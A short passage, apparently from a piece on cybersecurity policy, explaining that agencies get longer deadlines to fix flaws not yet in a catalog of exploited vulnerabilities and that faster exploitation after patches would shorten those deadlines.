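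The trend matters more for flaws that aren't in the catalog yet. Agencies have longer to fix these because attackers are assumed to usually take some time to start using them. If attackers began to exploit many more flaws within hours of a patch, those longer deadlines would be the first to shorten.
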